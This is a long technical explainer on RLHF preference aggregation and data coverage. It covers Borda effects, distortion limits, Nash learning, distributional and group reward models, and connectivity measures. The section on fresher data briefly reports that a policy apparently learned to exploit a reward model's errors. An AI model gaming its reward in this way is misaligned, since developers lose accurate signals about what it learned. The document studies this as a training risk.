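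### Changing the winner without changing anyone's mind

The theorem requires all pairs to be equally common, which is rarely true in a log. We can see what happens without this condition by keeping the same five people and making red–blue comparisons more common than red–green and blue–green comparisons, which stay equally common.

At some point red and blue must tie. Green then has the same predicted win rate against both, and this must equal the average of its actual rates, 0% against red and 40% against blue, so the prediction is 20%. For red, the model predicts 80% against green, which is 20 points too low, and 50% against blue, which is 10 points too high. These errors must cancel when weighted by how often each pair occurs, so red–blue comparisons must be twice as common as red–green ones. That happens when red–blue comparisons make up half of the total.

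| Share of comparisons that are red–blue | Red's score | Blue's score | Green's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third (all pairs equal) | 1.55 | 1.24 | 0 |
| One half | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Four fifths | 1.25 | 1.54 | 0 |

Above one half, blue wins. A developer could change the model's favourite colour just by changing which pairs go on the judges' screens.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the logging policy generates both answers in each pair independently, and produces red and blue equally often. Blue gets the higher reward if green makes up less than a fifth of the policy's answers, and red does if green makes up more. An update that makes the policy less likely to produce green could therefore reverse the ranking of red and blue. Halpern and colleagues prove more generally that when both answers are independent draws from the same source, the reward model ranks answers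 by their average win rate against that source's output.

Even this description fails when the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, for example because the developer always compares a new model with the current best one. The scores then depend on the whole pattern of which answers are paired, including how well the pairs connect the answers to one another.

Paraphrases have a similar effect. A language model may write the same answer in twenty slightly different ways, and each version counts as another opponent. Extra versions of green would help red, which beats green unanimously, more than they would help blue. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives each answer less weight the more near-duplicates it has. This makes the scores stable, but the developer must first decide how to measure the similarity of two answers.

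No real reward model meets the theorem's other condition, that each option's score can be set independently. A neural network computes all its scores from shared parameters, so raising one answer's score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and shows that the fitted reward can rank one answer above another that every judge prefers, which Borda would never do. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the proof uses two answers that differ very slightly. Ranking them the wrong way barely worsens the fit, while the features they share matter a great deal to other comparisons.

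Such unanimous pairs may be rare, and the proof doesn't show how often a large network makes this mistake. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a different fitting procedure for weighted-sum rewards and reports that it violates unanimity and majority preference less often than the usual Bradley–Terry fit. For a large reward model, a developer can at least check whether the model correctly ranks the unanimous pairs in the developer's own data.

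### Is red the wrong answer?

Maura-Rivero and colleagues object to a rule that picks red when three people out of five have blue as their first choice. They argue that overriding this majority fails what many would consider a minimum standard of democracy. They also object that red's victory depends on green, a colour with no chance of winning.

Red can be defended because nobody ranks it last. Two people rank it first and three rank it second, whereas two of the five rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those that have a narrower majority and strong opposition. Red would be a sensible choice if the five were colleagues painting a shared office.

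The same tendency can make a model dull, because an answer that everyone finds tolerable can beat a distinctive one that many people love and some dislike. Halpern and colleagues describe this as the classic criticism of Borda.

It is also unclear how much a standard designed for elections should count here. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out that an election picks a winner from a fixed list of candidates, while a reward model has to score answers that no judge has seen. They argue that the rule "whatever a majority ranks first should win" has no clear counterpart for reward models. This is a good reason not to treat the colour example as proof that RLHF is broken. But the problem remains, because training pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring answer, and for any one prompt that is close to picking a winner.

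No rule for combining people's preferences will satisfy everyone. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF. The theorem shows that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One of those conditions is that the group's ranking of two options shouldn't depend on where people rank a third. Dai and Fleisig warn against concluding that public input is hopeless, since which conditions matter depends on the decision.

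Borda also rewards dishonesty. If the three blue supporters claim to prefer green to red, red drops to 4 wins and green rises to 5, so blue wins with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider this a weakness of RLHF, though Dai and Fleisig consider it less pressing when there are very many possible answers. A paid contractor who sees a few random pairs has little reason to misreport preferences, but an organised group of users with a feedback button might do so.

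### How strongly people feel

The rankings don't record how much the choice matters to each person. Suppose the two people who rank red first value it at 1 and blue at 0, while the other three value blue at 1 and red at 0.9. Red's average value is then 0.94 and blue's is 0.60. If the first two instead value red at only 0.2 and the other three value it at 0.1, the rankings stay the same, but red's average falls to 0.14 while blue's stays at 0.60.

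Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example where this matters more. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off. These customers would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Poorer students lose information that could decide whether they can afford college.

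Suppose the chatbot has many possible answers and only one mentions the grant. That answer is worth 1 to 20 students in 100 and nothing to the other 80. Each of the other answers is worth nothing to the 20 and 0.1 to the 80. The average value is 0.20 for the answer that mentions the grant and 0.08 for any other.

Assume that each student chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model:

P(student prefers x to y) = σ(β(u(x) − u(y)))

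Here u is the student's utility for an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is the reliability parameter introduced earlier, now the same for every student. With β = 5, a student whose utilities for two answers are 0 and 1 picks the better answer 99.3% of the time.

A poorer student's vote is therefore 49 percentage points from a coin toss. A richer student, with a tenth as much at stake, picks the preferred answer 62% of the time, or 12 points from a coin toss. The poorer student's stake is ten times as large but moves the vote only four times as far, because the logistic curve flattens as the difference grows. The 20 strong preferences and the 80 weak ones almost exactly cancel, so the answer with the grant wins 50% of its comparisons. Every other answer also wins about 50%, so the votes don't distinguish the best answer from the rest.

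Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, turn this example's structure into a general limit. They define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. If each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

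(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

even with unlimited data. At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so the best possible guarantee is about 40% of the achievable average utility. The formula is the slope of the choice curve for the weakest preferences divided by its average slope up to the strongest one. In other words, it measures how much more each unit of utility moves the vote when little is at stake.

The limit gets worse as β rises, because more consistent judges reveal less about how much they care. Someone who always picks the better answer does so whether the difference is small or large. Giving each judge several comparisons could help in principle, because the pattern of one person's choices carries extra information. But Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit applies to any method that gives very little probability to an answer that loses to every other answer. Both Borda and its main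 rival have this property.

That rival is Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win head-to-head comparisons instead of fitting a score to each answer. The table shows what Gölz and colleagues prove about the two methods, with figures for β = 5.

| Setting | Distortion of standard RLHF | Distortion of Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No KL limit, both answers drawn independently | At most 6.4; for large β, at least about β | 2.5 |
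| KL limit, both answers drawn independently | Can grow exponentially with β | At most 2.5 |
| KL limit, answers in a pair drawn together | No upper limit | At most 2.5 |

Nash learning does better because its policy at least ties with every alternative that the KL limit allows, including the one with the highest average utility. This comparison is direct, so the curvature of the logistic function distorts it only once. Borda compares two answers indirectly, through how each does against the other answers, so the distortion enters twice. Borda's upper limit of 6.4 is the square of 2.5, calculated before rounding.

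The exponential case resembles what developers do when they include answers from a much stronger model in the comparisons. Suppose C is such an answer, and the model in training almost never writes anything like it. Of every 100 users, 97 value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 3 value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. With β = 5, A beats C in 3.2% of comparisons, and B beats C in 3.6% because those 3 users strongly prefer it. If 99% of the answers drawn for comparison are C, the fitted scores depend mostly on those two percentages, so B scores higher than A even though A would beat B in 71% of direct comparisons.

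None of this would matter if the trained model could produce C, but the KL limit prevents that. The model must choose between A and B, and it learns to give B, which has an average utility of 0.03, compared with 0.19 for A. This is a reason to collect some comparisons between answers the model could actually give, rather than relying on comparisons against one strong reference answer. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly standard RLHF can do when the judged answers come from the model's own starting policy.

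All these figures are worst cases, and a real population may come nowhere near them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled reward ranks answers by average utility when disagreement is milder, with individual departures from the average that are random, independent and similarly spread for every answer. The result doesn't cover the admissions chatbot, because the answer about the grant divides students far more than the others do. The answers to look for are therefore those that matter a great deal to a minority.

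### Whether average utility is the right aim

Distortion measures failure against average utility, so how much it matters depends on whether a developer should maximise average utility. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) gives the standard argument for doing so, which is that if the goal is the greatest expected welfare across users, training needs only each answer's average utility. Maximising average utility also gives the right result on the Pell Grant, where majority rule gives a poor one.

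Averaging utilities treats one person's 0.5 as equal to another's, and no comparison data can confirm that it is. It also gives the most weight to those who feel most strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues want the poorer students' strong preferences to count, but also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. For example, a few users who desperately want a chatbot to insult their neighbours would raise the average utility of insults.

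An average also doesn't show how much each user benefits. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but many people would choose the first. Gölz and colleagues themselves call high average utility necessary but not sufficient for serving a varied population. That seems right for most products, because a method that delivers a small fraction of the achievable average is hard to defend on any view, and two methods with similar averages can still distribute utility very differently.

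### Alternatives and the data they need

| Method | Data it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled Bradley–Terry model | Anonymous comparisons | The winner depends on which pairs judges saw |
| Nash learning | Anonymous comparisons covering the pairs that matter | No single score per answer; minorities can lose every time |
| Distributional reward model | Anonymous comparisons | Shows that people disagree, but not who or why |
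| Group or personal reward models | Several comparisons per person or group, and a way to place each new user | Thin data for each group; privacy; narrower answers |
| Protecting the worst-off group | Group rewards on a common scale | A small group can decide the outcome |

**Nash learning** builds on *maximal lotteries*, a voting rule that assigns each option a probability. The rule chooses the probabilities so that people prefer an option drawn from them at least as often as one drawn from any other lottery. For the five people, the rule always picks blue, because blue wins both of its contests. How often judges saw each pair doesn't affect the result, as long as they saw each one often enough to estimate its win rate.

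The probabilities matter when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. The maximal lottery gives each colour a probability of one third. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a model on this population with a self-play method from the Nash learning family, and it named each colour about a third of the time. Their standard RLHF model named green every time because of chance in training.

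For language models, Nash learning replaces the scoring model with one that takes two answers and predicts which would win. The policy then trains against versions of itself. This is more complicated than ordinary RLHF, and the developer has no score for each answer to use in a best-of-N filter or add to other rewards. It also needs more data for rare answers. Under the error bound of Gölz and colleagues, if the rarest answer appears half as often, the developer needs roughly four times as many comparisons for the same precision.

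*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the solution has to be random whenever no answer beats all the others. Randomness is fine for a question about favourite colours, but two patients who ask the same question about ibuprofen shouldn't get different advice by chance. Circles may also be common. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, under general preferences, a circle is almost certain to exist as the number of judges grows. A circle among poor answers would do no harm, though, because a better answer would still beat them all.

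The more serious objection is that Nash learning can ignore a minority completely. It gives the two people who like red their least favourite colour every time. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that the method's guarantee covers the average across the whole population but not any group within it.

**Distributional reward models** keep a score for each answer but add a spread. In the simpler version that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is

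Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. A large spread marks an answer whose value depends on something missing from the data, such as who is judging. Unlike the uncertainty in an ordinary estimate, this spread doesn't shrink as data accumulate.

One test of the idea used Anthropic-HH, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The model's input did not include which question each rater had answered. In the version with a mean and a spread, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined, which indicated that the model was missing relevant information.

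The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A distributional model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer, did so for 32% when answers were ranked by their average scores. Ranking them by a pessimistic score near the bottom of each range lowered this to 13%, so the improvement came from the pessimistic ranking, since predicting a range didn't help by itself. With that ranking, the distributional model's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model.

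This caution suits harmful requests, where an answer that pleases one set of raters and alarms another is probably bad. It would be a mistake for the Pell Grant, because even if the model learned every mean and spread correctly, the answer about the grant would have by far the largest spread, and a pessimistic score would rank it low. A distributional model is therefore better used to flag divisive answers, so that a person can work out why raters disagree, than to score them automatically. For Anthropic-HH, a stored label for the question each rater had answered would have shown the reason directly.

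**Group and personal reward models** use a separate reward for each group or person instead of one for everyone. The two people who like red get red, and the three who like blue get blue. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* offers a theoretical reason for this approach, based on a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. Any single rule that handles all possible preferences and respects unanimous ones can give at most one person the final say over their own affairs.

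Developers can form groups from demographic records or from patterns in people's votes, and each group then needs enough comparisons to fit a reward. Groups can overlap, and ten yes-or-no characteristics produce up to 1,024 combinations, most with few or no judges. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees* aims to avoid this problem with a single policy that has a guarantee for every listed group.

Personal models have even less data to learn from. According to Halpern and colleagues, they usually describe each user by a few numbers, such as weights on a shared set of reward components, which can be estimated from a handful of that user's choices. Halpern and colleagues also mention the risk that personal models reinforce what people already believe. That risk hardly matters for the length of an answer, and a personal model is probably the best way to handle the disagreement between the 70 raters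 and the 30. It is a poor way to handle disagreement about whether a chatbot should help someone stalk an ex-partner, because the person with the most at stake isn't the user.

**Protecting the worst-off group** means choosing the answer whose lowest group score is highest. If each person's first choice gets 2 points, their second 1 and their last 0, red scores 2 with one group and 1 with the other, while blue scores 0 and 2. Red wins because its lowest score is 1 and blue's is 0. Group size doesn't affect the result, so red would still win if the group that puts blue last were only two people in a million.

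The calculation needs scores that are comparable between groups, and Bradley–Terry scores aren't. Adding 100 to every score in one group changes none of the model's predictions for that group, but it would make the other group always count as the worst off. The developer has to set a common scale, for instance by deciding that some reference answer is worth the same to everyone, and that decision can determine the result.

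A rule that protects the worst off needs more than one comparison per person. If a large crowd splits 50–50 between two answers, everyone may be indifferent, or half may love the first and half the second. Anonymous single votes look the same in both cases, but the rule should treat them very differently. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences under fairly mild assumptions, and that the time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel. The first method needs a stable pseudonym for each person and the second needs the time taken, both of which the log should already hold.

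A developer who can't yet choose between these rules can apply several to the same judgements and look at the prompts where they produce different winners, as they do for red and blue. The choice of rule matters only for those prompts. More votes of the same kind won't show which rule to use there, so someone has to decide whether the question calls for a majority, a compromise or a separate answer for each group.

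## Checking that the comparisons cover what the policy will produce

When an answer is unlike any that the judges compared, the reward model's score for it is a guess. Before training a policy, a developer therefore needs to know whether the judges compared answers similar to those the policy is likely to give.

### What Bradley–Terry training fits

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, a paper at ICML 2026, work out what a Bradley–Terry fit recovers when its assumptions may be false. The fit minimises a quantity called the loss. They prove that, apart from a constant and a scale factor, the loss equals

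average over judged pairs of KL(true preference rate ‖ predicted preference rate)

Training finds the closest fit to the observed preferences by minimizing the average KL divergence, which here measures how far a predicted preference rate, such as 60%, is from the true one, such as 75%. The average weights each pair by its share of the comparison distribution, so common pairs count for more.

Suppose judges prefer the first answer 75% of the time in each of two pairs, one of which makes up half the data and the other 1%. Predicting 60% for the rare pair adds about 0.0005 to the loss, and so does predicting 73% for the common pair. If the model can't fit both, training will therefore leave a 15-point error on the rare pair to avoid an error of slightly more than 2 points on the common one. A pair that nobody judged has a weight of zero, so even a very wrong prediction about it doesn't change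 the loss.

If some set of scores matches every preference rate, those scores minimise the loss however often each judged pair appears. Pukdee and colleagues show that such scores exist if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers are drawn independently. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its share of the winners to its share of the losers. For example, an answer that makes up 30% of winners and 10% of losers scores ln 3, or about 1.1, while one that makes up 20% of each scores 0. The first beats the second in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of all comparisons and loses to it in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, so it wins 75% of the comparisons between them, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts.

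Real data can break this condition, for instance when someone creates the winning answer by editing the losing one. In a simulation with circular preferences that no scores could fit, predicted preference rates were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points after 131,072 comparisons, compared with 2.8 points for data that a Bradley–Terry model could fit. In such cases the mix of pairs affects the result, which is why it could change the winner among the three colours.

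### Two pools that never meet

The simplest coverage failure occurs when each group of annotators judges a different policy's answers, which is a common way to divide the work. Suppose pharmacists judge only policy A's answers and crowd workers judge only policy B's. For one prompt, policy A wrote a1 and a2, and the pharmacists prefer a1 75% of the time, which implies a score gap of 1.1. Policy B wrote b1 and b2, and the crowd workers prefer b1 90% of the time, a gap of 2.2.

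| | a1 | a2 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One perfect fit | 1.1 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Another perfect fit | 11.1 | 10 | 2.2 | 0 |

The second row adds 10 to both of A's scores. The gaps within each pool stay the same, so the loss does too, as it would with any other constant. Training on the first row favours b1, whereas training on the second favours a1 and ranks even A's worse answer far above b1. Another million comparisons within the pools would make the 1.1 and the 2.2 more precise but would not help determine the constant.

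*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) traces the need for comparisons between sets of items to a 1955 paper by Kendall. Without them, there is "no basis for ranking" one set against the other. We can picture the data as a graph with a dot for each answer and a line between any two answers that judges compared. The data can determine the scores, up to one shared constant, only if the lines connect all the dots.

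A single crossing comparison connects the graph but doesn't give a usable estimate. If a1 beats b1 in the only crossing comparison, the loss keeps falling as A's constant grows, and the best-fitting gap is infinite. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) gives the classical condition for a finite estimate: however we divide the answers into two groups, at least one answer in each group must beat an answer in the other. To fix the problem, the 2014 paper adds a small fraction of a win to both sides of every pair that judges compared. Adding half a win to each side turns a 1–0 result into 1.5–0.5 and reduces the estimated gap between a1 and b1 from infinity to 1.1. The fix works only if the graph is already connected.

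A few hundred crossing pairs work much better. If a1 beats b1 in 240 of 400 comparisons, the gap is 0.41, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.6. The developer can then place all four answers on a common scale: 1.1 for a1, 0.69 for b1, 0 for a2 and −1.51 for b2. With only 40 comparisons and the same 60% win rate, the interval would run from −0.2 to 1.0, so the developer couldn't be sure whether a1 or b1 was better.

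This repair has two limits. Bradley–Terry scores are comparable only within a prompt, so crossing pairs for the ibuprofen question don't connect the policies' answers to a tax question with each other, unless the reward model assumes that the difference between the policies carries over. Also, if pharmacists judge all the crossing pairs, the constant reflects their preferences, while the gap between b1 and b2 still reflects those of the crowd workers. Having both groups judge some of the same pairs would show whether they apply the same standards.

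### How a neural reward model hides the gap

When each answer has its own score, the missing constant is fairly easy to notice because the fit has no unique solution. A neural reward model computes scores from features that many answers share, so it will compare a1 with b1 even if no judge has made a similar comparison.

Suppose the model scores an answer using only its length and whether it cites sources. Policy A always cites sources, and policy B never does. The judges' choices within each pool imply that every extra 100 words is worth 0.5 points. But in each pair, either both answers cite sources or neither does, so the weight on citing sources has no effect on the loss. If training penalises large weights, as it often does, that weight shrinks to zero.

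The model then compares a 400-word answer from A with a 200-word answer from B. Based on length alone, it predicts a gap of 1.0, or a 73% chance that a judge prefers A's answer. If readers value sources at 2 points, the true figure is 95%. If they dislike sources by the same amount, it is 27%. Held-out comparisons from the two pools won't reveal the mistake, because none of them compares a sourced answer with an unsourced one.

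Shared features can also fill the gap correctly. If some of A's answers lacked sources, the pharmacists' choices would determine the weight on sources, and the model could apply it to B's answers without any crossing pairs. That would be reasonable if the people who matter value sources as much as the pharmacists do. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, explains that for models with features, whether the data determine the scores depends on the comparison graph and the features together. The developer therefore needs to count crossing pairs and also check whether the judged pairs vary in the features that distinguish the new policy's answers.

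### Measuring connectivity

*Connectivity*, as Pukdee and colleagues define it, combines the graph and the features in one number. Let f and g be any two reward models that the developer's method could produce, and let Δf be the difference between the scores that f gives the two answers in a pair. In its general form, the definition is

λ = the minimum over f and g of [average of (Δf − Δg)² over judged pairs] / [average of (Δf − Δg)² over target pairs]

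The target pairs are the ones that matter, such as pairs of outputs from the target policy. The numerator of λ measures how much two reward models disagree about the judged pairs, and the denominator measures how much they disagree about the target pairs. When λ is near zero, two reward models can fit the judgements almost equally well and still disagree strongly about the target policy's outputs. When the judged and target pairs have the same distribution, λ is 1.

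In the two-pool example, the two perfect fits agree on every judged pair and differ by 10 on every crossing pair, so λ is zero. The next table shows what happens when judges also compare a1 with b1 and split the remaining comparisons equally between the two pools. All six possible pairs are equally common among the target pairs.

| Comparisons on record | Connectivity |
|---|---|
| No crossing pairs | 0 |
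| 1% compare a1 with b1 | 0.015 |
| 10% compare a1 with b1 | 0.13 |
| All six pairs equally common | 1 |

If the set of possible reward models includes the true one, the squared error in the score gaps has an upper bound proportional to 1/λ. Cutting the crossing pairs from 10% to 1% therefore raises the bound ninefold. The rest of the bound is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting this increase would take about 81 times as many comparisons.

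For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the connectivity is the smallest ratio, across all combinations of features, of variation in the judged pairs to variation in the target pairs. Suppose 2% of judged pairs and 50% of target pairs compare a sourced answer with an unsourced one. The ratio for sources is 0.02/0.5, or 0.04. If length varies equally in both sets and independently of sources, its ratio is 1, so the connectivity is 0.04.

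Accuracy also depends on the *margin*, the score gap between two answers. An error of 0.3 can reverse a true gap of 0.2 but not one of 0.5. In simulations with 16 possible answers, Pukdee and colleagues found that spacing the true scores evenly, without changing their order, made the ranking easier to learn from few comparisons. They also varied how they chose the losing answers. Compared with uniform sampling, drawing them mostly from the lowest-scoring answers cut connectivity about a hundredfold, and drawing them mostly from the highest-scoring answers cut it more than five-hundredfold. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy, and raising it further didn't help when margins were very small.

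### A test on four datasets

The same paper tests the two measures on real preference data. The researchers took 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and fitted a weighted-sum reward to features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. The datasets include HH-RLHF, which is the Anthropic-HH dataset described earlier, PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrates on safety, and SHP, which comes from votes on Reddit replies. The researchers tested each reward on the same UltraFeedback comparisons, newly labeled by Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong public reward model.

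| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Neither margin nor connectivity alone accounts for the differences in accuracy. SHP has the smallest margin and the highest connectivity. It is more accurate than both safety-heavy datasets, which its much higher connectivity may explain, but less accurate than UltraFeedback, which has a larger margin. Even together, the two measures don't fully explain accuracy, because HH-RLHF has a larger margin than PKU-SafeRLHF and nearly four times the connectivity, yet is no more accurate.

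Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, especially when they also differ in who judged them and how carefully. The margins are gaps between the fitted rewards' own scores, because the true scores are unknown. The connectivity values are also hard to interpret in absolute terms. UltraFeedback's training pairs should score close to 1 against test pairs from the same dataset, but they score 0.0009. This is probably because the measure depends on the worst combination of thousands of features, and some combinations will always barely vary in a finite sample. Connectivity therefore seems useful for comparing two candidate datasets on the same target pairs, but there is no basis yet for setting a minimum acceptable value.

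### Coverage, and choosing cautiously

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed record of past behaviour, usually measure coverage with probabilities. For single answers, the coverage coefficient C of a policy is its largest importance weight. The ibuprofen target policy has C = 3, the weight of answer A. Typical error bounds grow with √(C/n), where n is the number of records, so this policy needs three times as many records as one with C = 1 for the same guarantee.

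*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains that methods picking the policy with the highest estimated reward need good coverage of every policy they might pick. That is rarely possible. If an answer consists of ten choices between two words, there are 1,024 possible answers, and no log can give each of them more than 1/1,024 of its records. A *pessimistic* method ranks policies by the lower bounds of their estimated rewards, as cautious best-of-N does for single answers. It needs good coverage only of the policy it is meant to match.

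Suppose judges have compared two answers, X and Y, with the same reference answer. X has won 700 of 1,000 comparisons. Y's true win rate is 50%, but judges have compared it only five times. Y has a 19% chance of winning at least four of those five, which would give it an estimated win rate of 80% or 100%. The maximum-likelihood fit, which makes the recorded choices most probable, would then score Y above X, and training would push the policy towards the worse answer. Collecting another million comparisons for X would not reduce that 19% chance.

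The pessimistic method instead compares the lower bounds of 95% intervals. X's lower bound is 67%, and Y's is only 48% even after five wins out of five, so the method always picks X. Jiang and Xie show why the method works in general. If every true value is above its lower bound, the picked answer's true value is at least as high as the best answer's lower bound, because the method picks the answer with the highest lower bound. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best answer's true value and its lower bound, and lucky results for rarely judged answers don't affect this limit.

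*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves a similar result for preference data. In its example, judges compare one of two pairs only once, and the worse option has more than a one-in-four chance of winning that comparison. The expected loss from the maximum-likelihood choice stays above 0.1 no matter how often judges compare the other pair, while the loss from the pessimistic choice shrinks towards zero.

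Pessimism can reject a rare answer that is better. If Y's true win rate were 90%, the method would still pick X after five comparisons, because Y would need ten wins in a row for its lower bound to pass X's. A developer who trains pessimistically and never collects new judgements could miss Y permanently.

A language model can give too many possible answers to put a separate interval on each, so the uncertainty has to come from the reward model. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes choosing the policy with the highest reward under the least favourable reward model that still fits the data. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic, and reports that a policy trained on it was of high quality without a KL penalty or other regularisation. Its guarantee assumes that the reward model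 can represent the true reward.

### When the guarantees run out

Probability ratios can be very large in real training. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) cites an RLHF run in which the average ratio between the trained and starting policies exceeded exp(25), or about 72 billion. The usual error bound is too loose to be useful when C is that large.

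But the ratio probably exaggerates the problem. It can arise from making each of the 250 word pieces in an answer about 10.5% more likely, and the answer may resemble many that judges have seen. Measures that take the reward model into account, as connectivity does, are less strict. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) uses a coverage coefficient that depends on the set of possible reward models, the target policy and a baseline policy. The coefficient needs the baseline because comparisons show only differences between answers.

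Coverage matters even more for methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on preference pairs. Suppose a policy gives two judged answers with probability 49.5% each and an unjudged answer with probability 1%. Judges prefer the first answer to the second 75% of the time. DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two judged answers change relative to each other. The loss is therefore the same whether training moves the judged answers to 74.25% and 24.75%, or cuts them to 3% and 1% and raises the unjudged answer to 96%.

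*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that methods of this kind can fail when the data cover only some of the possible answers, but reinforcement learning with a separate reward model can still have a guarantee if the model's scores are bounded. The reward model may still be wrong about the unjudged answer, but the KL penalty limits how far that answer's probability can rise. With scores between −1 and 1 and a KL coefficient of 1, a probability of 1% could rise to at most 7%.

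Long tasks need more data even with good coverage. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies records of many steps with a single score at the end. If the aim is to maximise the sum of the steps' rewards, the number of records needed grows with the fourth power of the number of steps, so a task twice as long needs 16 times as many. The paper's pessimistic method has a similar guarantee when judges compare whole records instead of scoring them. If the task counts as a success only when every step succeeds, the number needed can double with each extra step. A coding agent may therefore be hard to train from a log that records only whether the whole job worked, even if the log contains plenty of good runs.

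### Outputs from the policy or from another model

The theory so far suggests judging answers that resemble the target policy's. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, tested this with EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model. They had it write 64 answers to each of 20,000 prompts, in seven languages. A reward model scored the answers, and each training pair combined the highest-scoring answer with one that scored well below average. They then trained EuroLLM-9B on these pairs with DPO, and repeated the process with answers written by a smaller model, aya-3B.

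When trained on its own answers, EuroLLM-9B improved on its starting score in 10 of 14 settings, which included separate training for each language and joint training on all seven. Its largest gain was 3.6 points, on Italian tasks after training in Italian alone. In the same setting, training on aya-3B's answers lowered its score by 0.5 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains depend on a model learning from its own outputs.

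The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the Italian result suggests. After joint training, the average gain across the seven languages was about 0.4 points with EuroLLM-9B's own answers and 0.2 with aya-3B's, and aya-3B's answers did better on Danish and Italian. The comparison is also confounded, because aya-3B is a third of the size and the researchers sampled from it at a much lower temperature. A lower temperature makes a model's answers to a prompt more alike, which probably left less contrast within each pair.

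Fresher data didn't help in a second experiment. On Danish tasks, training on a fixed set of EuroLLM-9B's answers raised the score by about 0.6 points, while generating and scoring new answers during training left it within 0.2 points of where it started. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the policy was learning to exploit the reward model's errors. They call the result suggestive, since the experiment covered one language and used only 16 new answers per prompt. It is still a warning that new answers need reliable scores, because otherwise each round of training can add to the reward model's mistakes.

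*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) disagrees more directly. It trains models in two rounds, with every combination of their own answers and other models' answers, and finds that the better source varies even for the same model. It proposes that other models' answers work better early, when a model is still acquiring the preferences, and that the model's own answers work better later, when it is refining them.

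These results may be compatible, because early in training a better model's answers may be closer than the policy's own to those the policy will eventually give. EuroLLM-9B had already been through instruction training, so it was probably past that stage. A developer should therefore choose data that resembles the answers the finished policy will give, and who wrote the data is only a rough guide to that.

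### Closing the gaps

A developer can first tabulate the log by policy and by group of judges, and count the comparisons between each pair of policies. This takes minutes, and an empty cell is a sign of the two-pool problem. The developer can then sample pairs of answers from the current policy and calculate the connectivity between the judged pairs and this sample, using a weighted sum of the reward model's features. Pukdee and colleagues point out that a more flexible class of reward models that includes these weighted sums can't have higher connectivity, so a low result is a warning for that class too. The developer can also use the combination of features with the lowest ratio to help choose which pairs to judge next, although Pukdee and colleagues say that how to improve connectivity reliably is still an open question.

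Adding crossing pairs, which compare one policy's answer with another's, is the easiest fix when the log already contains the needed answers but nobody has compared them with each other. A few hundred may be enough if the difference between the policies is similar across prompts. It makes sense to spread the pairs over many prompts and include middling answers, since comparing only one policy's best answers with another's worst produces one-sided results.

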